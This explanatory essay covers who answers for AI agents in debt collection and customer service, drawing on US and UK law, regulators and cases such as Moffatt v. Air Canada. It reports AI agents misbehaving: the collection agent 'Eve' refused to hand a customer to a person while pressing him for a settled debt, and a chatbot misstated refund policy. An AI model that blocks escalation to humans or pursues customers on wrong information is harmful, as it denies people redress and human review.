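# Human oversight and accountability for AI agents in debt collection and customer service

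## How AI agents handle collections and customer service, and who is involved

Debt collection means getting people to pay overdue loans and bills. Lenders and landlords collect some debts themselves, hire agencies to collect many of the others, and sell some at a discount to debt buyers. Many of these firms now use AI agents to handle phone calls and messages. These agents are software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language). They talk to customers and take actions, such as agreeing a payment plan, without a person approving each step. Other businesses use the same kind of agent to open accounts, answer service requests and win back lapsed customers. Nutun, a South African collections company with its own agent, described the change to the magazine Intelligent CXO as a shift from AI that converses to AI that acts.

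In May 2026 Futurism retold a case that WIRED had reported. "Eve", a voice agent working for the collection company ProCollect, called a Seattle man identified only as Ben to collect $266 from a dispute with a former landlord. Eve asked whether he wanted to resolve it that day by card or bank transfer. Ben had already settled the dispute. The agent refused to connect him to a person, but one eventually came on the line and confirmed the settlement.

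Several parties could be responsible for that call. ProCollect placed it, and perhaps ProCollect or a supplier built Eve. Another company presumably trained the underlying language model. The landlord may never have passed on the news of the settlement, and ProCollect may have had staff assigned to monitor Eve. Futurism's account does not establish where the mistake arose, and who should be held responsible depends on how such a call works.

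### A collection call, step by step

Before a call, the creditor (the organisation owed the money) supplies a record for each account, with the customer's name, phone numbers, balance, payment history and notes of earlier disputes. If the debt has changed hands, the record may have passed through several companies' systems, and according to Futurism, it is unsurprising that errors creep in as these spreadsheets move from original creditors to second-hand buyers. The first decision about the customer is therefore made before the call, when a person or program records that they owe a particular sum. The record can also be out of date. In *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, Cline (2026) reports Nutun's technology chief, Hans Zachar, as saying that the AI was easier than the old systems beneath it, which processed data in batches rather than in real time. If payments post overnight,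 an agent calling in the afternoon will not have a record of a payment made that morning.

The next step is choosing whom to call. Nutun's software predicts how likely each customer is to pay and how much they can afford. Vendors, the companies that build or supply agents, leave much of this choice to their clients. Zowie's product page *Debt collection* describes how the client divides its accounts into segments and defines for each one which accounts to contact, how often, what to offer and when to escalate. Nobody decides individually whether or how often to call Ben, because a manager chooses these settings for a whole segment and the software places him in it.

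When someone answers the phone, the agent has to find out who it is. Collectors typically ask for a date of birth, part of an address or a reference number before they mention a debt. The agent then decides whether the person is the customer. If it wrongly accepts a flatmate or the new holder of a recycled number, that person learns about somebody else's debt. It can also reject the right person, preventing a customer who wanted to sort the matter out from doing so.

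Once satisfied, the agent tells the customer how much they owe and to whom, and says that the purpose of the call is to collect the debt. The customer replies, and the agent has to classify the reply, which may be the least visible decision in the call. Altur, a vendor of calling agents, advertises that its product can "negotiate, handle objections, and secure payments". A salesperson would treat "I've already paid that" as an objection to overcome, but in debt collection it may be a dispute, and the right response is to stop asking for money and check whether the customer has paid. An agent that mistakes a dispute for an objection will politely keep asking for money the customer may not owe.

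If the customer accepts the debt but cannot pay it all, negotiation follows. Zowie, a vendor, describes an arrangement in which the agent applies the rules, required disclosures and offer limits in the creditor's policy, while people handle disputes, hard negotiations and cases the policy does not cover. Within those limits, the agent still makes decisions such as how much to ask for first, how long to allow, and whether something the customer mentions, such as a lost job or an illness, marks them as vulnerable, meaning that their health, finances or circumstances make harm from poor treatment more likely. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), lenders have also begun using AI to take borrowers' requests for more time or smaller payments, and staff review the cases in which the borrower still finds the terms too high.

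The conversation ends in a payment, a payment plan, a refusal or a live handover, in which a person takes over while the customer is still there. The agent usually decides whether to hand over, using triggers that the firm or vendor has chosen. Nutun's agent passes complex arrangements to a person with a summary of the call, whereas Eve at first passed nothing on.

Finally, the agent records an outcome, such as a promise to pay, a wrong number, a dispute or a refusal. This entry feeds into the next calling list. If a customer says the debt is settled and the agent writes "refused to pay", the account goes back into the queue with a worse mark against it, and the next caller, human or machine, relies on that record.

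### Onboarding and reactivation

The same technology now covers the rest of a customer's dealings with a firm. Veritus sells lenders voice agents for everything from origination (making the loan) to collections, so a borrower may speak to the same vendor's software when taking out a loan and when being asked to repay it.

Onboarding, the opening of an account, starts with identity checks. The applicant supplies details and usually a document, and the system compares them with official records, fraud markers and lists of people under sanctions. It then accepts the application, refuses it or refers it to staff. For a credit product, it also sets a limit and a price. The consequential decisions are the identity match and the refusal. Ben could tell that his collection call was a mistake because he knew he had settled his debt, but an applicant whom the system has confused with someone of the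 same name may hear only that the firm cannot open an account, and so have no way to tell that anything went wrong.

Reactivation covers two different activities. In the first, a shop or phone company contacts lapsed customers with an offer. The agent or its settings determine whom to approach, how large a discount each person gets, and whether an old request not to receive marketing still applies. Mistakes here usually do little harm. The second is renewed contact about dormant debts, sometimes years after the last payment. This requires deciding whether the debt still exists, whether the firm has the right person, and whether the legal period for suing has expired. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, governs collectors through Regulation F. It forbids them to sue, or threaten to sue, over a debt after that period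 expires (CFPB, 2024). They may generally still ask for payment, and in some states a small part-payment restarts the period. An agent that persuades someone to pay $20 on an old debt can therefore change that person's legal position, even if neither of them detects the change.

### How many calls

Nutun gave unusually specific figures for its agent, Zoey, at a product launch in June 2026, though the figures are the company's own. Cline reports that Frikkie Craucamp, who led Zoey's development, told the audience the agent had made more than 1.8 million calls in the previous month and collected almost 7 million rand. Cline also puts Zoey's recoveries at close to 10 million rand a month, without explaining the difference. Zoey ran live during Craucamp's half-hour talk, attempting almost 6,000 calls and logging about 15 hours of conversation. Craucamp estimated that the totals would reach about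 90,000 attempts and 230 hours by the end of the day.

The 230 hours average about nine seconds for each of the 90,000 attempts, so most attempts must have gone unanswered or ended almost at once. Fifteen hours of talk in thirty minutes means about thirty conversations were running at the same time. Nutun also said that Zoey worked across more than 80,000 accounts. If that number held for the month of 1.8 million calls, the average account received around 22 attempts, or five a week. This estimate is rough because the launch figures may not all cover the same accounts.

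Like Nutun, Altur uses AI to collect debts, and it places over 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism. In *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*, Mzekandaba (2026) reported that Nutun plans to launch Zoey in the UK in November 2026 and in the US around February 2027. Nutun's systems already manage 25 to 30 million accounts, and its clients include large banks, retailers and utilities in both countries.

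### The chain of companies

A call can involve up to four kinds of company. The creditor, which is owed the money, may collect the debt itself or hire a collection agency. If it sells the debt, the buyer becomes the new creditor. The deploying firm is whichever of these companies uses an AI agent on its own customers or accounts. The vendor supplies the agent, and the model developer trained the language model the agent runs on. In Ben's case, the landlord was the original creditor and ProCollect was the deploying firm.

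The creditor controls the balance and usually the limits on offers. The deploying firm chooses the accounts and the calling schedule, and it employs the reviewers, the staff who check an agent's calls, messages or decisions. The vendor designs the conversation and builds in the means of escalation. The model developer shapes how well the underlying model follows instructions and interprets unclear answers, but it has probably never seen the account. More than one of these parties can contribute to a single wrong call, as when a creditor forgets to report a settlement and the vendor's agent then fails to recognise the customer's protest.

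One vendor can supply many deploying firms. Disrupts' *Murphy names ex-Revolut product chief CPO to scale AI debt agents*, an article based on the company's announcement, reports that the Barcelona vendor Murphy has voice agents in 34 banks across 15 countries. A fault in a shared component could affect calls at all of those banks in the same week, and each bank, seeing only its own complaints, might mistake it for a local problem.

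The division of roles also depends on the contract. Altur offers two arrangements. Under one, the client pays by the minute for agents that follow the client's rules. Under the other, Altur acts as the debt collector itself, for a fixed fee plus a share of what it collects. The software may be identical, but in the second arrangement Altur chooses how to use it and earns more when customers pay more.

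Nutun built Zoey in-house, so it is both the vendor and the deploying firm. Cline reports that Nutun's team combined existing language models and added its own collections analytics, so the models still come from outside developers. Nutun planned to offer Zoey to its outsourcing clients from July 2026 and to foreign clients from October. It would be a vendor to those clients and remain the deploying firm for the debts it owns.

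### What "responsible" and "in the loop" mean

People who argue over who is responsible for a call like Eve's often mean different things by "responsible". Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it can fall on a different party. Accountability means that if Ben asks why he got the call, somebody should be able to trace the record, find the error and tell him what will change, even if he lost no money. If he had paid the $266 a second time, who should refund it would be a question of liability.

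A contract may include an indemnity, a term by which one party agrees to cover specified losses of the other. A vendor might then pay for an error that the deploying firm still has to explain to its regulator. Some regulators also hold individuals accountable. In the UK, for instance, a senior manager is a named executive who answers personally to a financial regulator for an area of the firm, and who may have had no part in the call in question.

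With a human in the loop, a person approves a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts alone while a person monitors it and can step in. Zoey verifies the customer, negotiates a payment arrangement and concludes it with no person on the line, so it has at most a human on the loop. A firm can use both kinds of oversight, even within a single call. In the lending process that PYMNTS describes, the AI might grant a standard extension by itself, while a request for easier terms waits for a member of staff.

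Companies and journalists do not always make this distinction. Cline's article uses the heading "Humans in the loop" for a passage about software checking people, in which Zoey scores the calls of Nutun's human collectors. When a firm says it keeps humans in the loop, customers learn little unless it also says which decisions need human approval.

### The rules for a US collection call

An AI agent calling for a US collection agency must follow the same conduct rules as a human caller. Regulation F sets most of these rules, and states may add stricter ones. Consumers can sue for damages over violations of the underlying statute, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act.

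*§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, in the federal government's online eCFR (current to July 2026), limits whom a collector may talk to and when. With limited exceptions, a collector must not discuss the debt with anyone but the consumer, the consumer's lawyer, the creditor, a credit reporting agency, or the creditor's or collector's lawyers. "Consumer" includes a spouse, a guardian and the parent of a minor, but not an adult's flatmate or employer. The collector must not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the consumer's location unless it knows those hours are convenient for the consumer. It must not call a workplace if it has reason to know that the employer forbids such calls.

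The required disclosures can conflict with the need to keep the debt private from other people. The CFPB requires a collector to disclose in its first communication with the consumer that it is attempting to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In every later communication, it must disclose that the communication is from a debt collector. It must also identify itself meaningfully on the phone. The caller therefore has to give a name at once but withhold the reason for the call until it has checked who is listening, so the identity check comes early in the call.

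Voicemail is harder because the collector can't know who will play the message. The regulation therefore allows a "limited-content message," which gives a business name that doesn't indicate debt collection, asks for a reply, and supplies a phone number and the name of at least one natural person to contact. A message that named only "Eve" as the contact would not qualify. The CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* allow collectors to pre-record these messages but warn them to check the separate federal law on automated calls.

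The consumer must also receive validation information, either in the first communication or within five days of it. This includes the creditor's name, an itemised account of the balance, and the deadline for disputing the debt, which must be at least 30 days after the consumer receives the information. The effect of a consumer's objection depends on the type of objection and, in some cases, on whether it is in writing.

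| What the customer tells the collector | Form required | What the collector must do |
|---|---|---|
| The debt, or part of it, is wrong | In writing, before the dispute period ends | Stop collecting the disputed amount until it sends verification or a copy of a judgment |
| "I refuse to pay" or "stop contacting me" | In writing | Stop contact about the debt, apart from a few permitted notices |
| "Don't phone me" | None specified | Stop phoning; other channels remain open |
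| This time or place is inconvenient | None specified | Avoid that time or place |
| A lawyer is handling this debt | None specified | Deal with the lawyer, unless the lawyer consents to direct contact or fails to respond |

Telling a voice agent that a debt is settled does not trigger the collector's duty to stop collecting and verify the debt. But a spoken request for no more phone calls binds the collector immediately, however the customer words it. If the agent misses that request, the firm is in breach the next time it calls.

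The best-known rule limits how often a collector may call. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to violate the ban on harassing calls if it phones a person about a particular debt more than seven times in seven consecutive days, or phones again within seven days of a conversation about that debt, counting the day of the conversation as day one. Unanswered calls count, but calls that never connect to the dialled number do not. The limit applies per person and per debt, so eight unanswered calls about one debt in a week trigger the presumption even if they go to eight different numbers for the same customer, while a customer with three debts could receive 21 calls in a week without triggering it.

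The CFPB stresses that this is not a cap. A collector above the threshold can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it called back because the line dropped during a settlement discussion. Staying below the threshold does not guarantee compliance, and making seven calls in one day or continuing to call after the person has said they do not owe the money would count against the collector. Zoey's rough average of five attempts a week would be below the first threshold, though some accounts could be well above it. These rules do not cover South African calls in any case.

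Regulation F binds debt collectors, broadly those who collect for others or whose main business is collecting. It generally doesn't cover a bank or landlord pursuing its own customers in its own name. The CFPB bars collectors from selling a debt, or placing it with another firm for collection, when they know or should know that the consumer has settled it. In a case like Ben's, a landlord who sends a settled debt to an agency does not break that rule, because the landlord is not a debt collector. The agency itself could be liable under a different provision, which forbids it to misstate the amount or legal status of a debt. It has a statutory defence if the misstatement was a genuine mistake that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. For an agency in ProCollect's position, the outcome could therefore depend on how it checks a balance before its agent calls.

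## The case for holding the deploying firm responsible

The most direct answer is that ProCollect should be responsible for Eve's call, because ProCollect made it. UK regulators take this view of AI agents generally, and much of US collection law supports it. Supporters point out that the deploying firm chose to use an agent when it could have paid people to make the calls. The firm also decides which accounts the agent works on and what the agent may offer, and it keeps the money the agent collects or saves.

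Holding a collection agency responsible for its AI agent's errors gives it a reason to choose gentler settings. If only the vendor were responsible, the agency could set the agent to call as often as the law allows, offer only short payment plans and transfer almost nobody to staff. The agency would keep the extra money collected while the vendor dealt with the complaints.

The deploying firm is also the company a customer can most easily identify. Ben knew the name Eve and could find out the name ProCollect, but he had no practical way to learn who had built the agent or trained its underlying model, let alone which company had caused the mistake. Most people would give up if they had to work that out before complaining. Under this view, Ben can complain to the company that called him, and that company can try to recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it.

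Supporters often add that the firm has a relationship with the customer. That is truer of a bank or an airline than of a collection agency, since Ben never chose to deal with ProCollect. A shop loses customers if its agent treats them badly, but a debtor like Ben cannot switch to a politer collector, so the law has to supply some of the pressure to treat people well that competition puts on shops.

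Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, courts have long required employers to compensate people whom their employees wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. In a 2012 UK Supreme Court case about abuse at a Catholic school, Lord Phillips listed the usual reasons. The employer can generally pay or insure, the employee was acting on its behalf and as part of its business, and the employer created the risk by assigning the work and had some control over the employee. These reasons all apply fairly well to a company that uses an AI agent to handle its calls.

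The comparison is incomplete, because English courts do not generally extend vicarious liability to independent contractors, and a vendor looks rather like one. A firm could argue that it hired a specialist and the specialist got it wrong. That argument depends on whether a court regards the agent's words as the vendor's or the firm's own.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal faced a related argument in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that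 it did not give the discount after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference within a week of the first booking, and Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct policy and said the airline would look at updating it. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, mostly online.

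Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. It relied on its tariff, which sets its conditions of carriage, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, read Air Canada's first argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

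He then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation and found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement was untrue, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance on the statement was reasonable because Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site over another or check the two against each other. That reliance cost Moffatt money, since Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, less than the C$880 claimed, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

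The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably simpler than today's agents, and it only gave information. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not have to consider a mistake caused by an outside vendor. He also found that the airline had been careless, so the decision does not settle whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer.

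The central reasoning in Moffatt's case still applies readily to AI agents. If a company is responsible for a chatbot that describes its refund policy, it is hard to see why it would not be responsible for an agent that refuses the refund. Moffatt was also lucky to have written evidence, since someone given the same wrong answer by phone usually has to ask the company for the recording.

### UK consumer law

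The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, reaches the same result by comparing AI agents with staff. In its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so a business cannot use the independent contractor argument to avoid responsibility. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

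The CMA also expects a responsible business to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. The business should test the agent before using it, or check that the supplier has done so. It should then monitor the agent and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. For an agent that handles refunds, the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review its exchanges regularly and check that its decisions reflect each customer's request and the right time limits. The CMA calls this a "human in the loop", but regular review is closer to a human on the loop, because the agent may already have refused a refund before anyone reviews the exchange.

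The guidance sets out the CMA's view of existing law, and a court could disagree. But when Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) again referred businesses to the guidance and repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to AI agents as to any other product or service.

The CMA uses its power to fine companies, but its recent investigations would give a debt collector little reason to fear the 10% figure. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies for breaches of consumer law without first going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported that it had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. Since April 2026, it had imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. The six companies it began investigating in those six months include Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline, and none is a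 lender or a collection agency.

The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom all have an interest in AI agents and work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). One agent can concern all four, as Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out with the example of a retail assistant. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* summarises the regulators' position as being that existing law applies to agents and organisations remain responsible for complying with it. The ICO takes the same line on data protection. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, who said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", although he was discussing the companies that develop the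 models.

On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It chiefly concerns personal AI agents, which work for consumers and might compare loans or pay bills for them. The regulators describe how existing rules apply to these products and how they will cooperate as use grows. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. For a firm that uses an agent on its own customers, the CMA's March guidance is more directly relevant than either document, and so are the FCA's rules if the firm lends money or collects consumer credit debts.

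### From the firm to a named manager

The FCA authorises and supervises UK firms that lend to consumers or collect debts under credit agreements. On 24 November 2026 it set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

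The reference to senior managers matters because of the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other FCA-regulated firms since December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of their areas of responsibility. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can fine the manager personally or ban them from the industry.

The manager is held responsible for a breach only if the FCA proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The last part is known as the "reasonable steps" test. Suppose a lender's agent spends two months treating customers who mention a serious illness as people refusing to pay. The lender has probably broken several rules. Whether the head of collections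 has also failed depends on evidence such as the tests they asked for before launch, the complaint figures they received, and how soon they restricted the agent once complaints rose. A manager who approved the purchase and never checked on the agent again would probably fail this test.

It isn't always obvious which manager is responsible. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that many people may help approve an AI tool and keep it running. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, have said that firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms responsibility will fall to the holder of the chief operations function, who normally oversees technology. Smaller collection agencies usually have no such post, so the duty is likely to fall to the chief executive or another director. This may suit the regime's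 purpose well, since the person who decided to buy the agent would also answer for it.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, sets much of what the manager must answer for. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results and be able to show them to the FCA. A firm using an AI collections agent would need to know how many customers keep up the payment plans they agree to, and whether customers with health problems fare worse than others. A script with every required disclosure would not be enough if borrowers regularly agreed to payments they could not afford.

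UK customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty itself. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The Ombudsman handles complaints against regulated firms, and AI vendors are usually not regulated firms. A borrower complaining about an AI agent's behaviour therefore has a practical reason to pursue the lender or collection agency, whatever the vendor did.

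### The Mills Review and the FCA's examples

Executives had been telling the FCA that they did not know what "reasonable steps" meant for software that acts by itself. The FCA Board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report, published on 6 July 2026 with the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), draws on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and feedback from firms and consumer groups.

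Mills recommended keeping the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty but explaining more clearly how they apply. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports his view that firms remain accountable for outcomes even where parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. He accepted that this would get harder in practice, because models can change after a firm has approved them and staff may be unable to reconstruct why an agent made a particular decision. Without guidance, Mills warned, the FCA could find it harder to identify the individual who is really responsible, and managers could find it harder to show that they had meaningful control.

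According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), no firm that spoke to the review argued for changing the accountability model, but firms did want clearer guidance. The law firm also highlights Mills's argument for keeping responsibility personal. A company racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but a named manager who could lose a career has less reason to do so. This argument addresses a weakness in the case for holding the deploying firm responsible, which is that a large lender could pay for many mishandled calls out of what it saves on staff.

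Mills found that firms were unsure how to show good outcomes under the Consumer Duty when every conversation differs, and how to keep consent meaningful when a system acts continuously. He also noted that when a regulated firm relies on a model provider, customers with complaints may struggle to tell whether the firm, the provider, a platform or their own agent is responsible. In the survey, 67% of consumers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps and how firms should provide evidence of outcomes, and that it work with the Treasury and the Ombudsman on redress. As Freshfields notes, the report does not change any rules, and its larger proposals would need consultation first.

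The FCA has also published the examples of good and poor practice it had promised. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and revised on 1 December, draws them from its supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects the FCA to examine firms' use of AI more closely from now on. The examples also respond to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which asked the FCA in January to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

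The October examples probably don't settle the question managers were asking. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's criticism that they shed little light on what the FCA expects, and its headline refers to an "accountability gap" for senior management. Examples are of limited use here because the FCA applies the "reasonable steps" test after something has gone wrong, to one manager's conduct in one firm. Until the FCA has brought some cases about AI agents, managers will have to guess which steps count as reasonable, and the cautious ones will keep more records than they need.

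### Who answers for hired collectors in the United States

US federal law has no single rule making the deploying firm responsible for its AI agent. When a collection agency runs a vendor's agent in its own name, the agency is the caller, and the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) applies to it directly. The law is more complicated when one company hires another to collect, as when Altur takes on accounts for a fee and a share of the proceeds.

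Liability then depends largely on whether the hiring company is itself a debt collector under the FDCPA. In *Pollice v. National Tax Funding* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a company that met the definition could be liable for the unlawful acts of another collector working on its behalf. In *Clark v. Capital Credit & Collection Services* (2006), a different appeals court added that the hiring company must have control over the other's conduct. A creditor that does not meet the definition is generally not liable in this way. In *Wadlington v. Credit Acceptance Corp.* (1996), the court refused to hold such a company liable under the FDCPA merely because the lawyers it had hired were debt collectors.

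Debt buyers have tried to use that exemption. Crown Asset Management, which bought defaulted debts and left all contact with the debtors to agencies, argued that it was only a passive owner. The appeals court disagreed in *Barbato v. Greystone Alliance* (2019) because Crown's main business was getting those debts paid, even though others made the calls. A debt buyer that hands its accounts to an AI collector could expect the same ruling in that court, while a hospital that did so would probably not be liable under the FDCPA for the collector's calls.

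The hospital would still have some responsibility. Some states go further than federal law, and California applies many of the same conduct rules to creditors that collect their own consumer debts. The federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices also covers lenders and their service providers. A creditor becomes a debt collector under the FDCPA if it collects its own debts under a name that suggests a third party is involved. This would apply to a bank whose agent claims to call from an invented "Account Recovery Services", but not to one whose agent just introduces itself as "Eve".

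In June 2023 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on the risks of using outside companies. They told banks that hiring a third party does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law. They advised banks to plan the relationship, investigate the supplier, negotiate suitable contract terms, monitor performance and prepare for the relationship to end, with more effort where more is at stake. The guidance is not binding law and does not apply to independent collection agencies, but a bank that follows it will make similar demands of the agencies it hires.

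The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including a 2016 bulletin on how lenders and others should oversee their service providers. The withdrawal did not change the underlying law. The FDCPA and Regulation F still apply to collectors, the ban on unfair practices still applies to lenders, and the CFPB had no power to withdraw the 2023 guidance issued by bank regulators. American lenders therefore have much the same duties as before, but less official guidance on how to meet them.

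### A firm that cannot look inside its agent

A small collection agency might reasonably ask how it can answer for a model it cannot inspect. An agency with ten employees that buys an AI agent by the minute, for example, cannot examine the model's training, and nobody on its staff would know what to look for if it could. It cannot correct the model either. The vendor may switch to a newer model overnight, and an agent that handled disputes properly one day may mishandle them the next. Critics therefore see holding the agency responsible as punishing it for someone else's mistake.

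MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports the FCA as saying that it is a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* warns that a supplier's proprietary system may be too opaque for a regulated firm to show that it is complying. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the four UK regulators in the DRCF, notes that a lack of transparency may make it difficult for customers to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, and could put the organisation using the agent in breach of consumer, contract and data protection law. Participants in the DRCF's industry sessions on agentic AI said that responsibility fragments once third-party agents work inside a company's systems. They wanted tiered liability, with different companies answering for different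 parts.

Those who would hold the deploying firm responsible reply that an employer cannot look inside an employee's head either. The employer interviews people, starts them on simple work, listens to some of their calls and keeps them away from tasks they do badly. A firm can treat an agent in much the same way, by testing what it does, limiting what it is allowed to do, or declining to use it.

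The agency can test the agent without access to the model. Its staff could phone the agent, pretend to be customers who have already paid, vary the wording as much as they can, and count how often the agent keeps asking for money. This gives useful but limited assurance, because if the agent mishandled 1% of such replies, 300 test calls would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failure. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the agency would need about 3,000 calls without a failure, and it would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model. A ten-person agency can make 300 calls in a week or two, but for 3,000 it would need software to play the customers or a vendor willing to share its own test results.

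Limits on the agent's use cost less, and for a small firm they are probably the better answer. The agency can start with a few hundred accounts, restrict the agent to reminding people of a payment date, and send everyone who questions the debt to its staff. It can also ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and stop the calls if complaints rise. These measures would reduce the number of people an undetected fault could affect and the harm it could do to each of them, though they would not make the agent more accurate.

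The remaining option is not to use the agent, which critics find unrealistic. An agency whose competitors have cut their costs with AI may lose its clients if it keeps paying people to make the calls. US bank regulators acknowledged in their 2023 guidance that banks face a similar difficulty, because they cannot always get the information they want from a supplier. The regulators advised banks to record what they could not find out, and then to look for other evidence, add controls or consider a different supplier. A firm that can do none of these things and uses the agent anyway exposes its customers to a risk it could not measure. Commercial pressure explains why a firm would want to do this, but the debtors did not choose the agent and do not share in the savings.

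The reply is more convincing for some faults than for others. An agency can fairly be held responsible for calling too often, loading an old balance, or letting an untested agent negotiate with people who are ill. It is harder to blame the agency for a rare failure that careful testing missed, or for one that arrived in an unannounced update. The outcome in those cases depends on how the deploying firm's responsibility is defined. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so a small firm that tested sensibly might win a similar case, and the customer would then have to bear the loss or find the vendor. That defence is much weaker under the CMA's comparison with employees, because an employer is usually responsible for an employee's wrongdoing however carefully it trained them. The CMA's version is clearly better for the customer, but it would also make the small agency pay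 for some mistakes that only the vendor or the model developer could have prevented.

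## The case for giving vendors and model developers a share

The main reason for giving vendors a share of the responsibility is that if a ten-person agency has to pay for a fault only its vendor can repair, the customer gets compensation but the fault may remain. The vendor writes the agent's instructions, picks the underlying model and decides when to release a new version. It is also the only company that can compare failures across all its clients. Suppose an agent takes "I sorted that out with the landlord" for a refusal to pay. A vendor like Murphy, with 34 client banks, could combine three complaints from each and correct the fault everywhere with one update.

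Suppose the fault costs each of the 34 banks €20,000 a year in refunds and staff time, and repairing it would cost €200,000. Together the banks lose €680,000 a year, so the repair is worth making. But no single bank would pay €200,000 to save €20,000 a year, and a vendor that bears none of the losses has little direct reason to pay either. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which in this example is the vendor.

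The market may already give vendors a reason to reduce mistakes when they sell to a large bank that tests several products and negotiates refunds into its contract. Vendors can argue that such a bank will pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. But a small agency can't tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, so it can't reward the better vendor. And the debtors, who suffer many of the mistakes, have no say in the purchase.

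### The Credit Nirvana flaws

Some faults are almost invisible to the client. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes two security flaws in the systems of Credit Nirvana, an Indian vendor that runs collections software and AI calling agents for lenders. The independent researcher Eaton Zveare found the flaws and disclosed them in November 2026.

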